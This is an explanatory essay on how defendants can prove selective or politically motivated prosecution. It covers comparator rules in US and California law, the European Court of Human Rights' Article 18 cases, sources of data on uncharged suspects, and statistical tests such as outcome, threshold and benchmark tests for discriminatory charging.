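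The traffic point has some support, because a police captain had testified about the danger from passing cars. The point about anger is more troubling, because if a hostile crowd is a good reason not to make arrests, peaceful protesters will struggle to use less peaceful ones as comparators, even when both break the same law in front of the police. The court also considered what could have justified the officers' restraint, without requiring proof that they held back for those reasons.

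The plaintiffs appealed. *Appellants' Opening Brief* (Baptist, McIntyre and colleagues, 2026) argues that Boasberg weighed evidence he should have left to a jury and came close to demanding identical comparators. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the plaintiffs filed the brief in July.

### California's Racial Justice Act

California's legislature relaxed both requirements for criminal defendants in the Racial Justice Act of 2020. The act covers race, ethnicity and national origin, but not political belief or party membership. Legislators wrote it partly in response to *McCleskey*, in which the Supreme Court had suggested taking statistical arguments to legislatures.

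A defendant who wants the prosecutors' records must show "good cause". In *Young v. Superior Court* (2022), a California appeals court held that this means a plausible account, based on specific facts, of how a violation could or might have occurred. It declined to adopt the stricter federal test from *Armstrong*. The list of 24 black defendants offered in *Armstrong* might well have been enough under California's rule.

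To win, the defendant must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that a violation occurred, but need not prove intent. The defendant can prove one kind of violation without comparators, by proving that a judge, lawyer, police officer, expert witness or juror in the case showed racial bias towards the defendant.

Another kind of violation requires a comparison. The evidence must show that prosecutors charged the defendant with a more serious offence than defendants of other races who behaved similarly and were similarly situated. It must also show that prosecutors in the county more often sought or obtained more serious convictions against people of the defendant's race. Comparators need not be identical. Judges may consider aggregate data, and under a 2022 amendment a disparity can count even if it is not statistically significant. Prosecutors can answer with race-neutral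 reasons for the difference.

Before judgment, a judge can remedy a disparity by reducing the charges, removing an allegation that would lengthen the sentence or starting again with a new jury. After judgment, a judge can set aside the conviction or sentence. With these options, a judge doesn't have to choose between ignoring a disparity and freeing someone who may be guilty.

A similar law for politics would make discovery much easier. A Democrat charged after a referral from Pulte could point to Pulte's list of targets, who are nearly all Democrats. That evidence would probably be specific enough to meet the "good cause" standard, and the defendant would not first have to find Republicans with similar mortgage papers.

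Winning a selective prosecution claim would be harder, because the act's rule compares defendants only with other defendants. An ally of the government whom prosecutors never charged would not be a defendant, so lawmakers would have to extend the rule to people whom prosecutors investigated but declined to charge.

Lawmakers would also have to define a political opponent. Criminal justice records usually include race but not party, and a definition based on party registration would miss the president's many critics within his own party. If the definition relied on public criticism instead, people could qualify by criticizing the president after learning they were under investigation. Lawmakers could limit this by counting only opposition that began before the investigation.

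Another problem with county-wide statistics is that prosecutions of politicians may be too rare to compare. A California county may have thousands of drug or robbery cases, but a federal prosecutor's office may handle only a few cases against politicians in a decade. Combining offices would increase the numbers but mix decisions by different prosecutors, as in the Baldus study. A political version of the act would therefore be most useful for common charges against ordinary people, such as assault at demonstrations, where there are enough defendants on each side to compare.

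### Proving a political purpose from context

The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to restrict certain rights for stated purposes, for instance by detaining someone they reasonably suspect of a crime. Article 18 forbids them to use those restrictions for any other purpose. People can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, normally after trying the national courts. The United States is not a party to the convention.

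In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the claimant was a former prime minister whom the authorities arrested after his party lost power. One night, while he was awaiting trial, officials secretly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about the death of another former prime minister and the finances of a former president. The court found, by nine votes to eight, that obtaining this information had by then become the main purpose of his detention.

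The judges did not find that the original arrest was mainly political, although prosecutors were pursuing other senior figures from his party. They held that when a government has several purposes, the case depends on the predominant one, which can change during a detention. They also stopped requiring direct proof. The standard is still proof beyond reasonable doubt, but judges can infer a hidden purpose from the circumstances and the authorities' behavior.

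*Navalnyy v. Russia* (2018) relied on a pattern in the treatment of one man, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom police arrested seven times at public gatherings between 2012 and 2014. The court focused on two of the later arrests and found no legitimate aim for them. It considered them alongside the earlier arrests and Russia's increasingly strict protest laws, and concluded that the real purpose was to suppress political pluralism.

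*Kavala v. Türkiye* (2019) concerned Osman Kavala, a businessman and human rights campaigner whom the authorities detained in 2017 over mass protests in 2013 and an attempted coup in 2016. The court found no reasonable suspicion that he had committed the alleged offences. Prosecutors had relied largely on lawful activities and waited years to act, and they filed the indictment a few months after President Erdoğan had publicly attacked him. The court concluded that the detention was meant to silence him and discourage other campaigners.

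None of these claimants needed a comparator set. Much of their evidence, such as delays and official statements, is the kind American judges consider in vindictive prosecution cases, but a discreet government leaves less of it.

Article 18 is also less helpful to an opponent who probably committed an offence. Navalny and Kavala won partly because the authorities had little or no legitimate ground for detaining them. Merabishvili's original arrest rested on reasonable suspicion, and the court upheld it. If prosecutors had strong evidence of fraud against an opposition leader but ignored equally strong evidence against ten government allies, judges might still decide that punishing fraud was the main purpose. Evidence about the ten allies would show the unequal treatment much more clearly than speeches or suspicious timing.

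A judgment also cannot free a prisoner by itself. The European court called for Kavala's immediate release, but Türkiye kept him in custody, and in April 2022 a Turkish court sentenced him to life in prison. That July, the European court ruled that Türkiye had failed to comply with its judgment.

### The 2012 definition of a political prisoner

In October 2012, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the body of national legislators linked to the same human rights system, adopted a definition of "political prisoner" that a detained person can meet through any one of five conditions. One is that the authorities, for political motives, detained the person in a discriminatory manner "as compared to other persons". The others cover detention that violates basic freedoms, is imposed for purely political reasons, is clearly out of proportion to the offence, or follows an unfair trial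 with apparent political motives.

This definition includes a comparator test and several alternatives, so someone without comparators can still qualify. But it does not specify how similar the "other persons" must be or how many a claimant needs. It also applies only to people in detention, which would exclude a politician on bail.

The assembly's definition is not binding, and agreeing on its wording did not settle how to apply it. In January 2013, the assembly rejected a draft resolution on political prisoners in Azerbaijan by 125 votes to 79.

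### Burdens and consequences

The rules differ in who must prove what, and in what a successful claim achieves:

| Rule | What the person must show | What the authorities can answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal selective prosecution | Similar people went uncharged, and officials had a discriminatory purpose | The comparators differ, or there was a lawful reason | Possible dismissal |
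| Retaliatory arrest | Objective evidence that police rarely arrest for such conduct, then that speech motivated the arrest | They would have made the arrest anyway | Damages |
| Free-speech claim in Washington | The city left similar people with another viewpoint alone, under a policy or custom | The situations differed in a way that mattered | A declaration, damages or an order to enforce the law evenly |
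| Racial Justice Act, comparison claim | Prosecutors treated similar defendants of other races more leniently, as part of a county pattern | Race-neutral reasons explain the difference | Anything from reduced charges to a cancelled conviction |
| Article 18 | A hidden purpose predominated | A legitimate purpose predominated | A binding judgment against the state, often with compensation |
| 2012 definition, discrimination condition | Political motives and worse treatment than others | No fixed procedure | Political pressure |

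Some of the leniency reflects the smaller consequences of a mistake. Wrongly accepting a survey like Gonzalez's may make a town pay damages it did not owe, while wrongly dismissing criminal charges may let an offender go free. This is a reasonable argument for requiring strong proof before dismissal, but a weaker one for requiring it before discovery, because an order for records leaves the charges in place. California's law makes that distinction by requiring a plausible account at the discovery stage and proof of a violation later.

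## Obtaining data on people who were not charged

A baseline charging rate is the number of people charged divided by the number who did the same thing. The people charged are fairly easy to count because charges are normally public. Most of those who were not charged have no public record of what they did. Some were never caught, and others appear only in an agency's files or in a prosecutor's note closing the matter.

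Suppose prosecutors charge 12 people with lying on mortgage forms. The indictments don't show whether investigators knew of 15 offenders, in which case most were charged, or 1,500, in which case a charge was rare and needs explaining.

### What the federal records contain

The case-management system of the US attorneys' offices is the closest thing to a list of uncharged suspects. Staff enter the matters that agencies refer to them, along with the referring agency, the main suspected offence and the outcome. If a prosecutor declines to prosecute, a code gives the reason, such as insufficient evidence or prosecution by another authority. For years, the Justice Department has posted versions of these records with the names removed. TRAC, a research group founded at Syracuse University, has obtained further records through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits, and publishes counts by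 district, agency and offence.

A declination code gives little information about why prosecutors declined a case. "Insufficient evidence" could describe a suspect who was probably innocent or one whom agents barely investigated. The records have a category for official corruption, so a researcher can count how often prosecutors decline such cases, but a senator's suspected mortgage fraud may be filed with all other mortgage fraud cases.

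Two other databases come from the judicial branch, so the Justice Department does not control their publication. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, tracks defendants from the filing of a case to its end. The US Sentencing Commission covers people who were sentenced, in much more detail, including their criminal history and the money lost in a fraud. Both can help show whether a defendant faced an unusually heavy charge or sentence, but neither includes anyone whom prosecutors declined to charge.

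Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, are a less obvious source and in some ways a better one for political cases. Since 2016 the law has required them to report to Congress on senior employees whose misconduct they have substantiated, including whether they referred the matter to the Justice Department and whether it declined to prosecute. These employees are real comparators because their conduct and the department's decision are both known. But the reports often leave out names, and they cover executive branch officials, not members of Congress or critics outside government. The reports' reliability also depends on the inspectors' independence. Talking Points Memo reported in 2026 that Pulte had gutted the inspector general's office that investigated him.

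Journalists can find people whom no agency examined, for instance by reading mortgage documents in county land records. However, a reporter who starts looking after an opponent's indictment will probably look first at the president's best-known allies. That search can identify good individual comparators, but it can't establish a charging rate.

| Source | Who is in it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US attorneys' records | People whom agencies referred to prosecutors | Few facts about the conduct or the strength of the evidence |
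| TRAC | Mostly the same people | Depends on what the department releases |
| Federal Judicial Center | Defendants in federal court | Nobody who went uncharged |
| Sentencing Commission | People convicted and sentenced | Nobody acquitted or uncharged |
| Inspectors general | Federal employees they investigated | No legislators or outside critics |
| Journalism | Whomever reporters chose to examine | No systematic selection |

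The data are also slow to come out. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which builds its figures from several of these systems, published its fiscal 2023 results in 2025. Declination data for individual offices can be available sooner. In 2026, The Washington Times reported rates for Washington through fiscal 2025. Even so, a defendant charged in 2026 may have to rely on a baseline that predates the administration that brought the charge.

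### Why the files stay closed

The detailed facts are in investigative files, and several legal rules keep defendants from seeing them. Grand jury secrecy forbids prosecutors and jurors to disclose what happened before a grand jury, partly to protect people it investigated but did not indict. A judge can lift the secrecy for a defendant who shows that something in the proceedings may be a ground for dismissal. That exception is meant for problems in the defendant's own case and rarely helps someone looking for comparators.

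The deliberative-process privilege protects the advice officials give one another before a decision. It can cover a memorandum recommending against charging someone, which is the document most likely to explain why a comparator was not charged. The privilege generally does not cover purely factual material, and a judge can override it if the need is great enough. A court could therefore order the government to produce a table of who was referred, for what and with what outcome, while letting it withhold the memoranda.

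Uncharged people also have a strong interest in privacy, because they have no trial at which to clear their names. In one Illinois case, protesters surrounded an immigration agent's vehicle outside a federal facility in Broadview in September 2025, and prosecutors charged six of them. Four remaining defendants asked for records to support a claim that prosecutors had chosen them for their politics. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois replied in its *Government's Response to Defendants' Motion to Compel* (2026) that most of the crowd wore masks and could not be identified, and that prosecutors had not charged several people they did identify because the evidence was weaker or the conduct less serious. One of those people was a Chicago alderman who had called for abolishing Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The office withheld the names from its public filing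 and offered to give them to the judge privately.

The decision not to charge the alderman is some evidence that prosecutors were not charging every political opponent they could. But the defence could not use an anonymous description to check what he had done. The uncharged protesters presumably shared the defendants' views, so they don't show how the office treats people with different politics. The office said it knew of no comparable incident at the facility, so useful comparators would have to come from elsewhere.

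As in *Oyler*, even a well-documented comparator may not count if officials had never heard of the person. *United States v. Mumphrey*, decided in 2016 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, illustrates how much this rule can matter. Police and federal agents ran a joint operation against small-scale drug dealing in San Francisco's Tenderloin district, and all 37 people prosecuted were African American. In a survey of drug users there, 56% of sales involved African American sellers. The defence also found about 60 dealers of other races who had been arrested in the area but not federally charged.

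Judge Edward Chen ordered discovery about the police, who knew about the uncharged dealers. He denied discovery about the prosecutors because nothing showed that those who made the charging decisions knew about these dealers. He also remarked that knowledge seems to bear more on discriminatory purpose than on discriminatory effect. This distinction is sensible because an uncharged dealer is evidence of unequal results whether or not a prosecutor knew about him. A defendant could send prosecutors the names of uncharged people and the evidence against them, then see whether the prosecutors act. But their response would be weak evidence of the original motive because it would come after the decision to charge the defendant.

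### Messages from the president

Records of what a president told the Justice Department might settle a question of motive that comparisons cannot. *Trump v. United States* (2024) makes those records somewhat harder to obtain. The Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, which it said include discussing investigations and prosecutions with the department.

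The 2024 ruling concerned a president's own criminal liability and did not make his messages secret in somebody else's case. A defendant can still rely on *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which required a president to hand over tapes for a criminal trial and treated the confidentiality of his conversations as an interest that judges weigh against the needs of the case. But the government can cite the 2024 opinion's description of prosecution as an exclusively presidential power to argue that judges should stay out. The immunity also makes it less likely that a later criminal investigation of the president will bring the messages to light.

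A defendant must first have some reason to think such messages exist. In the Broadview case, the US attorney's office said that nobody in the White House or at Justice Department headquarters had influenced the charges, and that it did not discuss the defendants' identities with headquarters until it had approved a draft indictment. The defence had no direct way to test these claims without discovery.

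### Easier access to agents' records

The most detailed attempt to build a comparator set from real data came out of a series of stings in Chicago. An undercover agent of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) would pose as a disgruntled drug courier and tell a target about a fictitious "stash house" full of cocaine and protected by armed guards. The target would recruit a crew to rob it, and agents would arrest them on the day of the planned robbery.

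Justia's *United States v. Davis* recounts that Paul Davis recruited six others for a stash-house robbery. All seven were black, as were about four in five of the 94 defendants in Chicago's stash-house cases. Their trial judge ordered the government to produce a wide range of records from prosecutors and investigators. According to Midpage's *United States v. Paul Davis* (2015), the government refused and suggested that the judge dismiss the indictment so it could appeal.

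In July 2015 the full Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, found the order far too broad. It held that *Armstrong* blocked access to the prosecutors' records because the defendants had again listed only people who were charged. But it allowed a more limited inquiry into the agents, reasoning that the presumption of regularity protects prosecutors but not agents, who routinely testify and have their honesty challenged by defence lawyers. It added that discrimination by agents would be unconstitutional even if prosecutors then treated all the cases they received alike.

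In *United States v. Askia Washington*, Judge Fuentes described the steps the Seventh Circuit had laid down. The trial judge should start with the defence's evidence and, if necessary, statements from the agents. If these suggested that race had affected the choice of targets, the judge could read the agency's targeting criteria in private and make further inquiries. Discovery could extend to the prosecutors only if those inquiries produced enough evidence to satisfy *Armstrong*. A defendant without comparators could therefore look for some in the agents' records.

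In 2017 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, adopted the same distinction in an opinion by Fuentes. The court also reasoned that police officers and agents lack prosecutors' absolute immunity from lawsuits, and that the stings followed written policies and manuals, which a judge can examine. Under its rule, a defendant needs reliable statistics, or something equivalent, that support a reasonable inference of discrimination. The defendant does not have to identify people whom agents passed over, since records of people nobody investigated are unlikely to exist. The government conceded in that case that neither the Third Circuit nor the Supreme Court had ever found enough evidence to allow discovery into prosecutors' decision-making.

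The Ninth Circuit joined them in 2018 with Judge Nguyen's opinion for a divided panel in *United States v. Daryle Sellers*. The court required only "something more than mere speculation" for discovery about the agents. The blog post *Case o' Week* (2018) gives the figures behind the claim. In such stings in the Los Angeles region, 39 of 51 defendants were black or Hispanic, and one ATF agent testified that 55 of the 60 people indicted through his operations were people of colour.

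This easier route has limits. Fuentes noted that the Fourth and Tenth Circuits apply the *Armstrong* standard to investigators too. In an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit (2020) observed that its own rule might cover only stings of this kind. In *USA v. Green* (2025), it upheld a refusal of discovery to a black man caught in an online sex-trafficking sting. A defendant who gets the records still needs clear evidence to have the case dismissed, at least in the Third Circuit.

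The distinction could nevertheless matter in political cases, where the suspicious choice often comes before a prosecutor is involved. The Seventh Circuit's reasoning expressly covered agents' decisions about which suspects to refer for prosecution. Someone Pulte referred could argue that the same reasoning applies to Pulte's files. A court might answer that a housing regulator is not a law enforcement agency, or that the stash-house rulings concern race and stings.

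### Nearly 300,000 comparators

The records from two other Chicago cases, against Abraham Brown, Antonio Williams and members of their crews, allowed a full statistical test. Chief Judge Rubén Castillo first ordered discovery in July 2013. The government estimated that it eventually handed over more than 5,000 pages, including material on its informants and tactics. Castillo also approved the appointment of an expert for the defence, Jeffrey Fagan of Columbia Law School, and oversaw the subpoenas that obtained criminal histories from the Illinois State Police.

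ATF's manual told agents to look for violent offenders. Fagan (2016), in *Report of Jeffrey Fagan, Ph.D*, therefore built a pool of people with convictions for crimes such as murder, robbery and aggravated assault. He added people with drug and gun convictions because prosecutors had said in court that those mattered too. The pool contained 292,442 people in the eight counties where the cases arose. The police data identified fewer than 0.1% of them as Hispanic, so he estimated ethnicity from surnames, using census figures. Most of the defendants' addresses were missing, so he could not compare people in the same neighbourhoods.

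Fagan calculated that the chance of randomly drawing a group with the defendants' racial make-up from this pool was below 0.1%. He then used three methods to adjust for differences between the two groups, including age and criminal record. In one, a black person's odds of becoming a stash-house defendant were about 3.4 times a white person's before any adjustment, and about 2.5 times after adjusting for age, sex and violent offences. The results of all three methods pointed to discrimination against black people.

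The government's expert, Max Schanzenbach of Northwestern University, objected first to the pool. A conviction for drug possession does not suggest that someone would attack armed drug dealers, and nothing indicated that ATF could have reached most of these people. He looked at narrower groups within Fagan's data, and the disparity shrank:

| Group | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Stash-house defendants | 78.7% | 9.6% |
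| Fagan's whole pool | 55% | 17% |
| Arrested for a violent offence | 71% | 15% |
| Convicted of armed robbery | 72% | 16% |
| Arrested for home invasion with a firearm | 75.4% | 12% |

Of the 94 people ATF chose, 74 were black. If ATF had chosen at random from Fagan's pool, about 52 would have been black. If it had chosen at random from people arrested for armed home invasion, about 71 would have been.

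Schanzenbach's second objection was that ATF had chosen only the initial targets among the 94 defendants, and those targets had recruited their relatives and friends. Agents never met 32 of the defendants before the day of the arrests, and another 14 came from two investigations that the FBI had started. Treating each crew member as a separate choice by ATF made the pattern look much less likely to have arisen by chance than it was.

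Nine judges with pending stash-house cases heard both experts in December 2017. Castillo ruled in 2018 that the defence had proved neither discriminatory effect nor discriminatory purpose. He agreed with both of Schanzenbach's objections and added some of his own. The pool included people convicted as early as 2000, who might have been dead, in prison or long out of crime by the time of the stings. It also included all of LaSalle County, which is 95% white and nearly 100 miles from Chicago, because of one defendant. Castillo thought the stings should end and said he was denying the motions reluctantly.

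The objection about recruitment seems to me decisive against Fagan's probabilities, but the narrower pools have problems too.

Arrest records partly reflect where police look for offenders. Many of the defendants were not experienced robbers. Of the 94, 65 had no conviction for the violent crimes in ATF's manual, and 19 had no convictions at all. Those 19 would not have qualified for Fagan's pool, let alone a pool of armed robbers. The comparison needed people who would have agreed to the robbery if asked, but no database identifies them. A list of everyone the informants had suggested, including anyone the agents turned down, would have come closer to that group.

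Using only the initial targets would have fixed the recruitment problem but left only 24 cases, and Fagan acknowledged that a sample that small would give unstable results. A political baseline would face the same limit, because adding thousands of uncharged people does not increase the number of politicians whom prosecutors charged.

### What a disclosure law would have to collect

Defendants now depend on a judge's order for most of this information, and the government can avoid complying by giving up the case, as it did with Petrova and, until its appeal succeeded, with Wilson and Beasley. A law that required agencies to collect the data routinely would remove that option. For each matter, the record would need to include:

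- a permanent number for the person, so that researchers can follow a file that one office closes and another reopens
- the date and source of the first lead, including any request from a political appointee
- the conduct in standard terms, such as the type of false statement and the amount of money involved
- the evidence that investigators had at each decision
- every decision to stop, by agents as well as prosecutors, with a reason written at the time
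- any contact about the matter from the White House or from officials outside the normal chain of approval

The executive would probably resist the last item, citing *Trump v. United States*. Agencies already hold most of the other items in some form, and software could help put them into standard categories.

Political affiliation should stay out of the prosecutors' system, because asking them to record it would draw their attention to something they must ignore. A separate body could record it later from public facts, such as offices held, candidacies and statements made before the investigation began.

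Removing names would protect most people but not prominent ones. Even without a name, a record of a senator's disputed mortgage on a holiday home might identify the senator to anyone who follows politics. The public could receive totals for large groups, while judges and experts for both sides examined individual records under a confidentiality order. That would be fairer than the offer in the Broadview case, which would have let the judge see the names without necessarily showing them to the defence.

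No reporting system can list offenders whom nobody detected. For offences that leave paperwork, auditors could check a random sample of officials from both parties to estimate, before anyone is accused, how common the conduct is. Such audits would intrude on people not under suspicion, so a law would have to restrict what the auditors could pass to prosecutors.

Agencies could also evade the law by looking into someone informally and opening a file only if they found something. Automatic logs of who searched which records would make this harder. In a case like Pulte's, the logs could show whose mortgages officials had looked up, including those of people they never referred.

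## Statistical tests for unequal charging

A researcher with records of both charged and uncharged people can test whether prosecutors held a president's opponents to a different standard from everyone else. Most of these tests come from research on racial discrimination in policing and lending.

### Comparing charge rates

The benchmark test needs only the number of people in each group who did something similar and the number whom prosecutors charged. The result is a subtraction:

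difference = share of opponents charged − share of others charged

If prosecutors charge 30 of 100 opponents and 10 of 100 other people, the difference is 20 percentage points. This is evidence of bias only if the two groups' cases were otherwise alike. If the opponents told bigger lies or left clearer evidence, fair-minded prosecutors would charge more of them too. Researchers call this the denominator problem (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016, *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*).

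Matching reduces the problem by comparing cases that are alike in their recorded features. The analyst sorts the cases into cells, subtracts one group's charge rate from the other's within each cell, and averages the differences, weighting each cell by its share of all cases. Suppose the 200 people above all misled a lender, and the only recorded feature is the amount of money involved:

| | Opponents charged | Others charged | Difference |
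|---|---|---|---|
| Large amount | 24 of 60 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 points |
| Small amount | 6 of 40 (15%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 10 points |
| All cases | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 points |

The matched difference is 10 points. The rest of the original gap arose because more of the opponents' cases involved large amounts. The 95% confidence interval for the matched difference is roughly −2 to 22 points, based on the standard-error formula in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020). Even with 200 cases, chance could explain the remaining difference.

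With many recorded features, most cells would contain only one or two cases, so researchers use regression, which estimates a single average difference by assuming that each feature affects charging in a regular way. Gaebler and colleagues applied regression to about 26,000 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for the alleged offence, criminal history and other features, the rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower than for similar white people, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

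Neither method can adjust for unrecorded features, such as forensic evidence, which the county's data left out. Gaebler and colleagues calculated that a missing factor as informative as criminal history could not have reversed the direction of their result on race, but one as informative as the alleged offence could have.

Matching on more features can hide bias. Suppose prosecutors are pursuing people who attack the president on television, and most of those people are opponents. An analyst who compares only people with similar television records will miss much of the bias. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that deciding what to hold equal is a choice about which kind of discrimination to measure, and that statistics alone cannot settle it. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment and found that Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied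 with ethnicity, but showed no preference when those traits were equal.

Given the law on selective prosecution, an analyst should match on legitimate charging factors, such as the size of a fraud, but not on political speech.

### Comparing conviction rates

The outcome test does not require data on uncharged people. The economist Gary Becker proposed it for bank loans. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may be holding minority applicants to a higher standard. For prosecutions, the analyst compares each group's conviction rate among people charged. If opponents are convicted less often than other defendants, prosecutors may be charging them on weaker evidence.

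Suppose courts convict 60% of charged opponents and 85% of charged allies. The gap of 25 points looks like strong evidence of a double standard. But suppose also that prosecutors charge anyone whose chance of conviction is at least 50%, whatever the person's politics, and that the cases they bring have these strengths:

| | Weaker half of cases | Stronger half of cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
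| Opponents | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Allies | 75% | 95% | 85% |

The charging decisions are unbiased because every case clears the same 50% threshold, yet the conviction rates are exactly the ones that looked suspicious. The test goes wrong because a double standard would affect the borderline cases, while a conviction rate averages all cases, including the strongest. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

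The same conviction rates would fit a biased office that charged opponents when the chance of conviction was at least 50% but allies only when it was at least 75%. To tell the two situations apart, an analyst would need to know whether prosecutors had declined to charge any allies whose chance of conviction was between 50% and 75%.

Convictions are also an imperfect measure of how strong a case was. A jury in a city that dislikes the president may be quicker to acquit his opponents. Some cases end for reasons unrelated to guilt, as Letitia James's did. Counting these cases as failures would make the evidence against opponents look weaker than it was, but leaving out every dismissal could hide cases that prosecutors dropped because the evidence was weak.

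Combining the benchmark and outcome tests gives better protection against error. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that if both tests point to the same group, that group faces a different threshold, provided one assumption about the cases holds. For prosecutions, the warning sign is that prosecutors charge opponents more often but convict a smaller share of those they charge. If opponents' cases were weaker and the standard were the same for everyone, prosecutors would normally charge a smaller share of opponents.

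Suppose the prosecutors in the example reviewed 100 files on each side and, using the 50% threshold, charged 40 opponents and 60 allies. The outcome test would indicate bias against opponents and the benchmark test would indicate bias against allies, so the combined test would correctly give no conclusion.

Gaebler and Goel applied their test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies searched Black people on weaker evidence than white people, and that 32 did the same to Hispanic people. The outcome test alone suggested that about a third of the agencies were biased against white people relative to Black people, which conflicts with most other research on police searches.

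The combined test relies on the assumption that as cases get stronger, the proportion involving opponents either keeps rising or keeps falling. This can fail if investigators know much more about one group than the other. Suppose agents rush their work on 100 opponents, so that half appear to have a 55% chance of conviction and half a 65% chance. They investigate 100 allies thoroughly and find that half have a 10% chance and half an 85% chance. With a 50% threshold for everyone, prosecutors charge all the opponents and half the allies, and they convict 60% of the charged opponents and 85% of the charged allies. The combined test would wrongly indicate a lower charging threshold for opponents, when the difference came from the quality of the investigations.

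Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches, but this does not establish that it holds for investigations of politicians. Their proof also uses raw charge rates, so an analyst who matches cases first would need to show that the proof extends to matched cases. Partly for this reason, *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review that adjusts the rates in this way, describes its design only as "inspired by" the test.

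### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu and colleagues tried to solve the problem of averages by estimating each group's threshold directly. They designed their threshold test for police searches, but the same reasoning can apply to charges:

1. Every case has some chance of conviction. Within each group and each prosecutor's office, these chances follow a curve with an average and a spread.
2. Prosecutors charge a case if its chance of conviction is above their threshold for that group.
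3. The charge rate is the share of the curve above the threshold, and the conviction rate is the average strength of the cases in that share.
4. A computer looks for the curves and thresholds that best reproduce the actual rates. It reports an estimated threshold for each group, with a range of uncertainty.

In the example with the single 50% threshold, the test should ideally estimate a threshold of about 50% for both groups and attribute the gap in conviction rates to the allies' stronger cases.

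Each group in each office has three unknowns (the average, the spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues drew two hypothetical situations with identical search and success rates but opposite biases. To choose between such possibilities, they assume that the differences between groups follow the same pattern in every department. This lets them combine data from many departments, and they used 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina.

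That assumption is hard to defend for political cases. If one US attorney's office receives hurried files on the president's critics while other offices do not, the difference in evidence between opponents and allies will vary from office to office. There are also far too few prosecutions of politicians to check the curves. Gaebler and Goel object that the results depend on the exact form of the model. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that the test takes considerable statistical knowledge to understand and carry out, which is a serious drawback if a judge has to rely on it.

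The newest version of the threshold test is designed for comparing two sets of conditions. Police find it harder to see a person's race after dark, so researchers have run threshold tests separately on stops made in daylight and in darkness. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found that doing this with New York stops produced very different estimated risk curves for the same racial group in daylight and in darkness, even though a change in the light should not affect how likely people are to carry contraband.

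The new version of the test requires one curve for both conditions and does not let the threshold rise after dark. In a simulation of 50 precincts with built-in bias, the standard test gave few false alarms but missed many biased precincts. The new version detected more of them but estimated the thresholds less accurately.

A political equivalent could compare charges shortly before and after a change of administration. This would assume that the mix of cases reaching prosecutors stayed much the same, but new appointees can quickly change that mix by telling agents whom to investigate.

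### Cases that never reach prosecutors

Records that begin with an arrest or a referral can do worse than hide an earlier bias. They can make it appear to run the other way. Suppose 100 opponents and 100 allies commit the same offence, with 20 serious cases and 80 minor ones on each side. Agents refer every opponent to prosecutors but only the allies with serious cases:

| | Opponents | Allies |
|---|---|---|
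| Serious cases referred | 20 | 20 |
| Minor cases referred | 80 | 0 |
| Serious cases charged | 18 | 18 |
| Minor cases charged | 24 | 0 |
| Charged, as a share of referrals | 42% | 90% |
| Charged, as a share of all offenders | 42% | 18% |

An opponent who committed the offence was more than twice as likely as an ally to face a charge, but an analyst with only the referrals would see prosecutors charging allies more than twice as often as opponents.

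*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) described this problem in studies of police violence. If officers stop white people only for serious crimes but stop others for almost anything, the white people in the records will be more dangerous on average. Police may then use force against a larger share of them, which looks like bias against white people.

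Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York police stops from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in the stops implied that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people were discriminatory. Correcting for that bias raised the estimate to 39%. The correction required a figure for how many of the stops would not have happened if the person had been white. Stop records cannot supply that figure, so the researchers took it from earlier research, but no comparable figure exists for politicians.

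Gaebler and colleagues replied that data on arrested people can still answer a narrower question: whether prosecutors, given the files they received, treated similar people alike. They set two conditions:

- The analyst must have every factor that affects charging decisions and is unevenly spread between the groups.
- Every type of case in the comparison must include people from both groups.

In the referral example, the analyst could compare only the serious cases, where prosecutors charged 90% of each group. Agents referred no allies for minor cases, so nobody could tell from these records whether prosecutors would have charged an ally over one.

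Gaebler and colleagues tested their argument with simulated data in which police discriminated in arrests and wrote biased reports. The estimates of bias in charging were accurate as long as the analyst had the same reports as the prosecutors, but wrong when the reports were missing.

Their argument works best if one person prepares the file and another decides whether to charge. They imagine changing the race stated in a police report and seeing whether the prosecutor decides differently. It is much harder to imagine changing the party of a senator whom the prosecutor already knows from the news. The two roles are also no longer separate if the same officials direct the investigation and press for the charge, which is a concern in closely supervised cases such as Abrego Garcia's. The strength of the evidence may then be a result of the bias, in which case adjusting for it would hide part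 of the bias the analyst wants to measure.

### Evidence the analyst cannot see

Since some relevant factor is nearly always missing, an analyst should ask how powerful it would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a simple measure called the E-value. It starts from the risk ratio, RR, which is one group's charge rate divided by the other's:

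E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If prosecutors charge 30% of opponents and 10% of others, the risk ratio (RR) is 3 and the E-value (E) is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. A hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it were associated with both being an opponent and being charged, each by a risk ratio of about 5.4. If one association were weaker than that, the other would have to be stronger.

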